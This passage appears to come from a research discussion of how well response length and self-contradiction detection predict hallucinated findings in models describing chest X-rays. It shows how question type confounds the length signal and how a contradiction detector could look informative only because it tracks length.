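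The length of a response can predict errors. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) asked six models three kinds of question about 856 chest X-rays: an open-ended description, a yes-or-no question about one condition, and a list of possible diagnoses. Depending on the model, 62% to 82% of responses contained an invented or missing finding. Response length in characters predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.782 across all models, and 0.908 for InternVL2. Flagging every response longer than about 745 characters would have caught 69% of the responses with errors and wrongly flagged 11% of the others.

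Contradictions were far too rare to match this. A judge classified errors by type for five of the models and counted 149 self-contradictions among about 39,500 errors, or 0.4%. Even if each one was in a different response, only 1.2% of responses contained one. The judge may have recorded some contradictions as invented findings, but it would have had to do so very often to change this conclusion.

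However, much of length's ability to predict errors comes from differences between question types. Yes-or-no questions produced short responses with few errors, while requests for open-ended descriptions and lists of diagnoses produced long responses with many. Within each type, length had an AUROC of 0.449 for yes-or-no questions, which is slightly worse than guessing, 0.645 for open-ended descriptions, and 0.789 for lists of diagnoses.

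The type of question alone can explain almost all of InternVL2's 0.908. According to the published error rates, the model made errors on 33.9% of yes-or-no questions, 97.2% of descriptions and 98.6% of diagnosis lists. Because the three kinds of question were equally common, a rule that predicts an error whenever the question is not yes-or-no would have an AUROC of about 0.90, and counting characters adds almost nothing to that.

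Contradictions could seem informative for the same reason, because longer responses contain more pairs of statements. Suppose half of a model's responses have 5 sentences, and 30% of those responses contain an error. The other half have 20 sentences, and 80% of those responses contain an error. No response contains a contradiction, but the detector wrongly reports one in a random 0.1% of pairs. It would flag 1% of the short responses and 17% of the long ones. Among the flagged responses, 77% would contain an error, compared with 53% of the rest, even though every flag is false and adds no information about errors beyond what length provides.

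A fair test would compare responses of similar length to the same type of question, and check whether those with contradictions are wrong more often. Researchers could also predict errors from length and question type, then measure how much the contradiction flag improves the prediction. Wang and Li ran a similar test on other signals. When they added the model's stated confidence, the type of question and the number of abnormalities in the image to a prediction based on length, its AUROC rose only from 0.843 to 0.858.

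The flagging calculation for CV-Bench did not control for trace length. Since harder questions tended to produce more descriptions of the image, simply flagging long traces might have caught many of the same errors.
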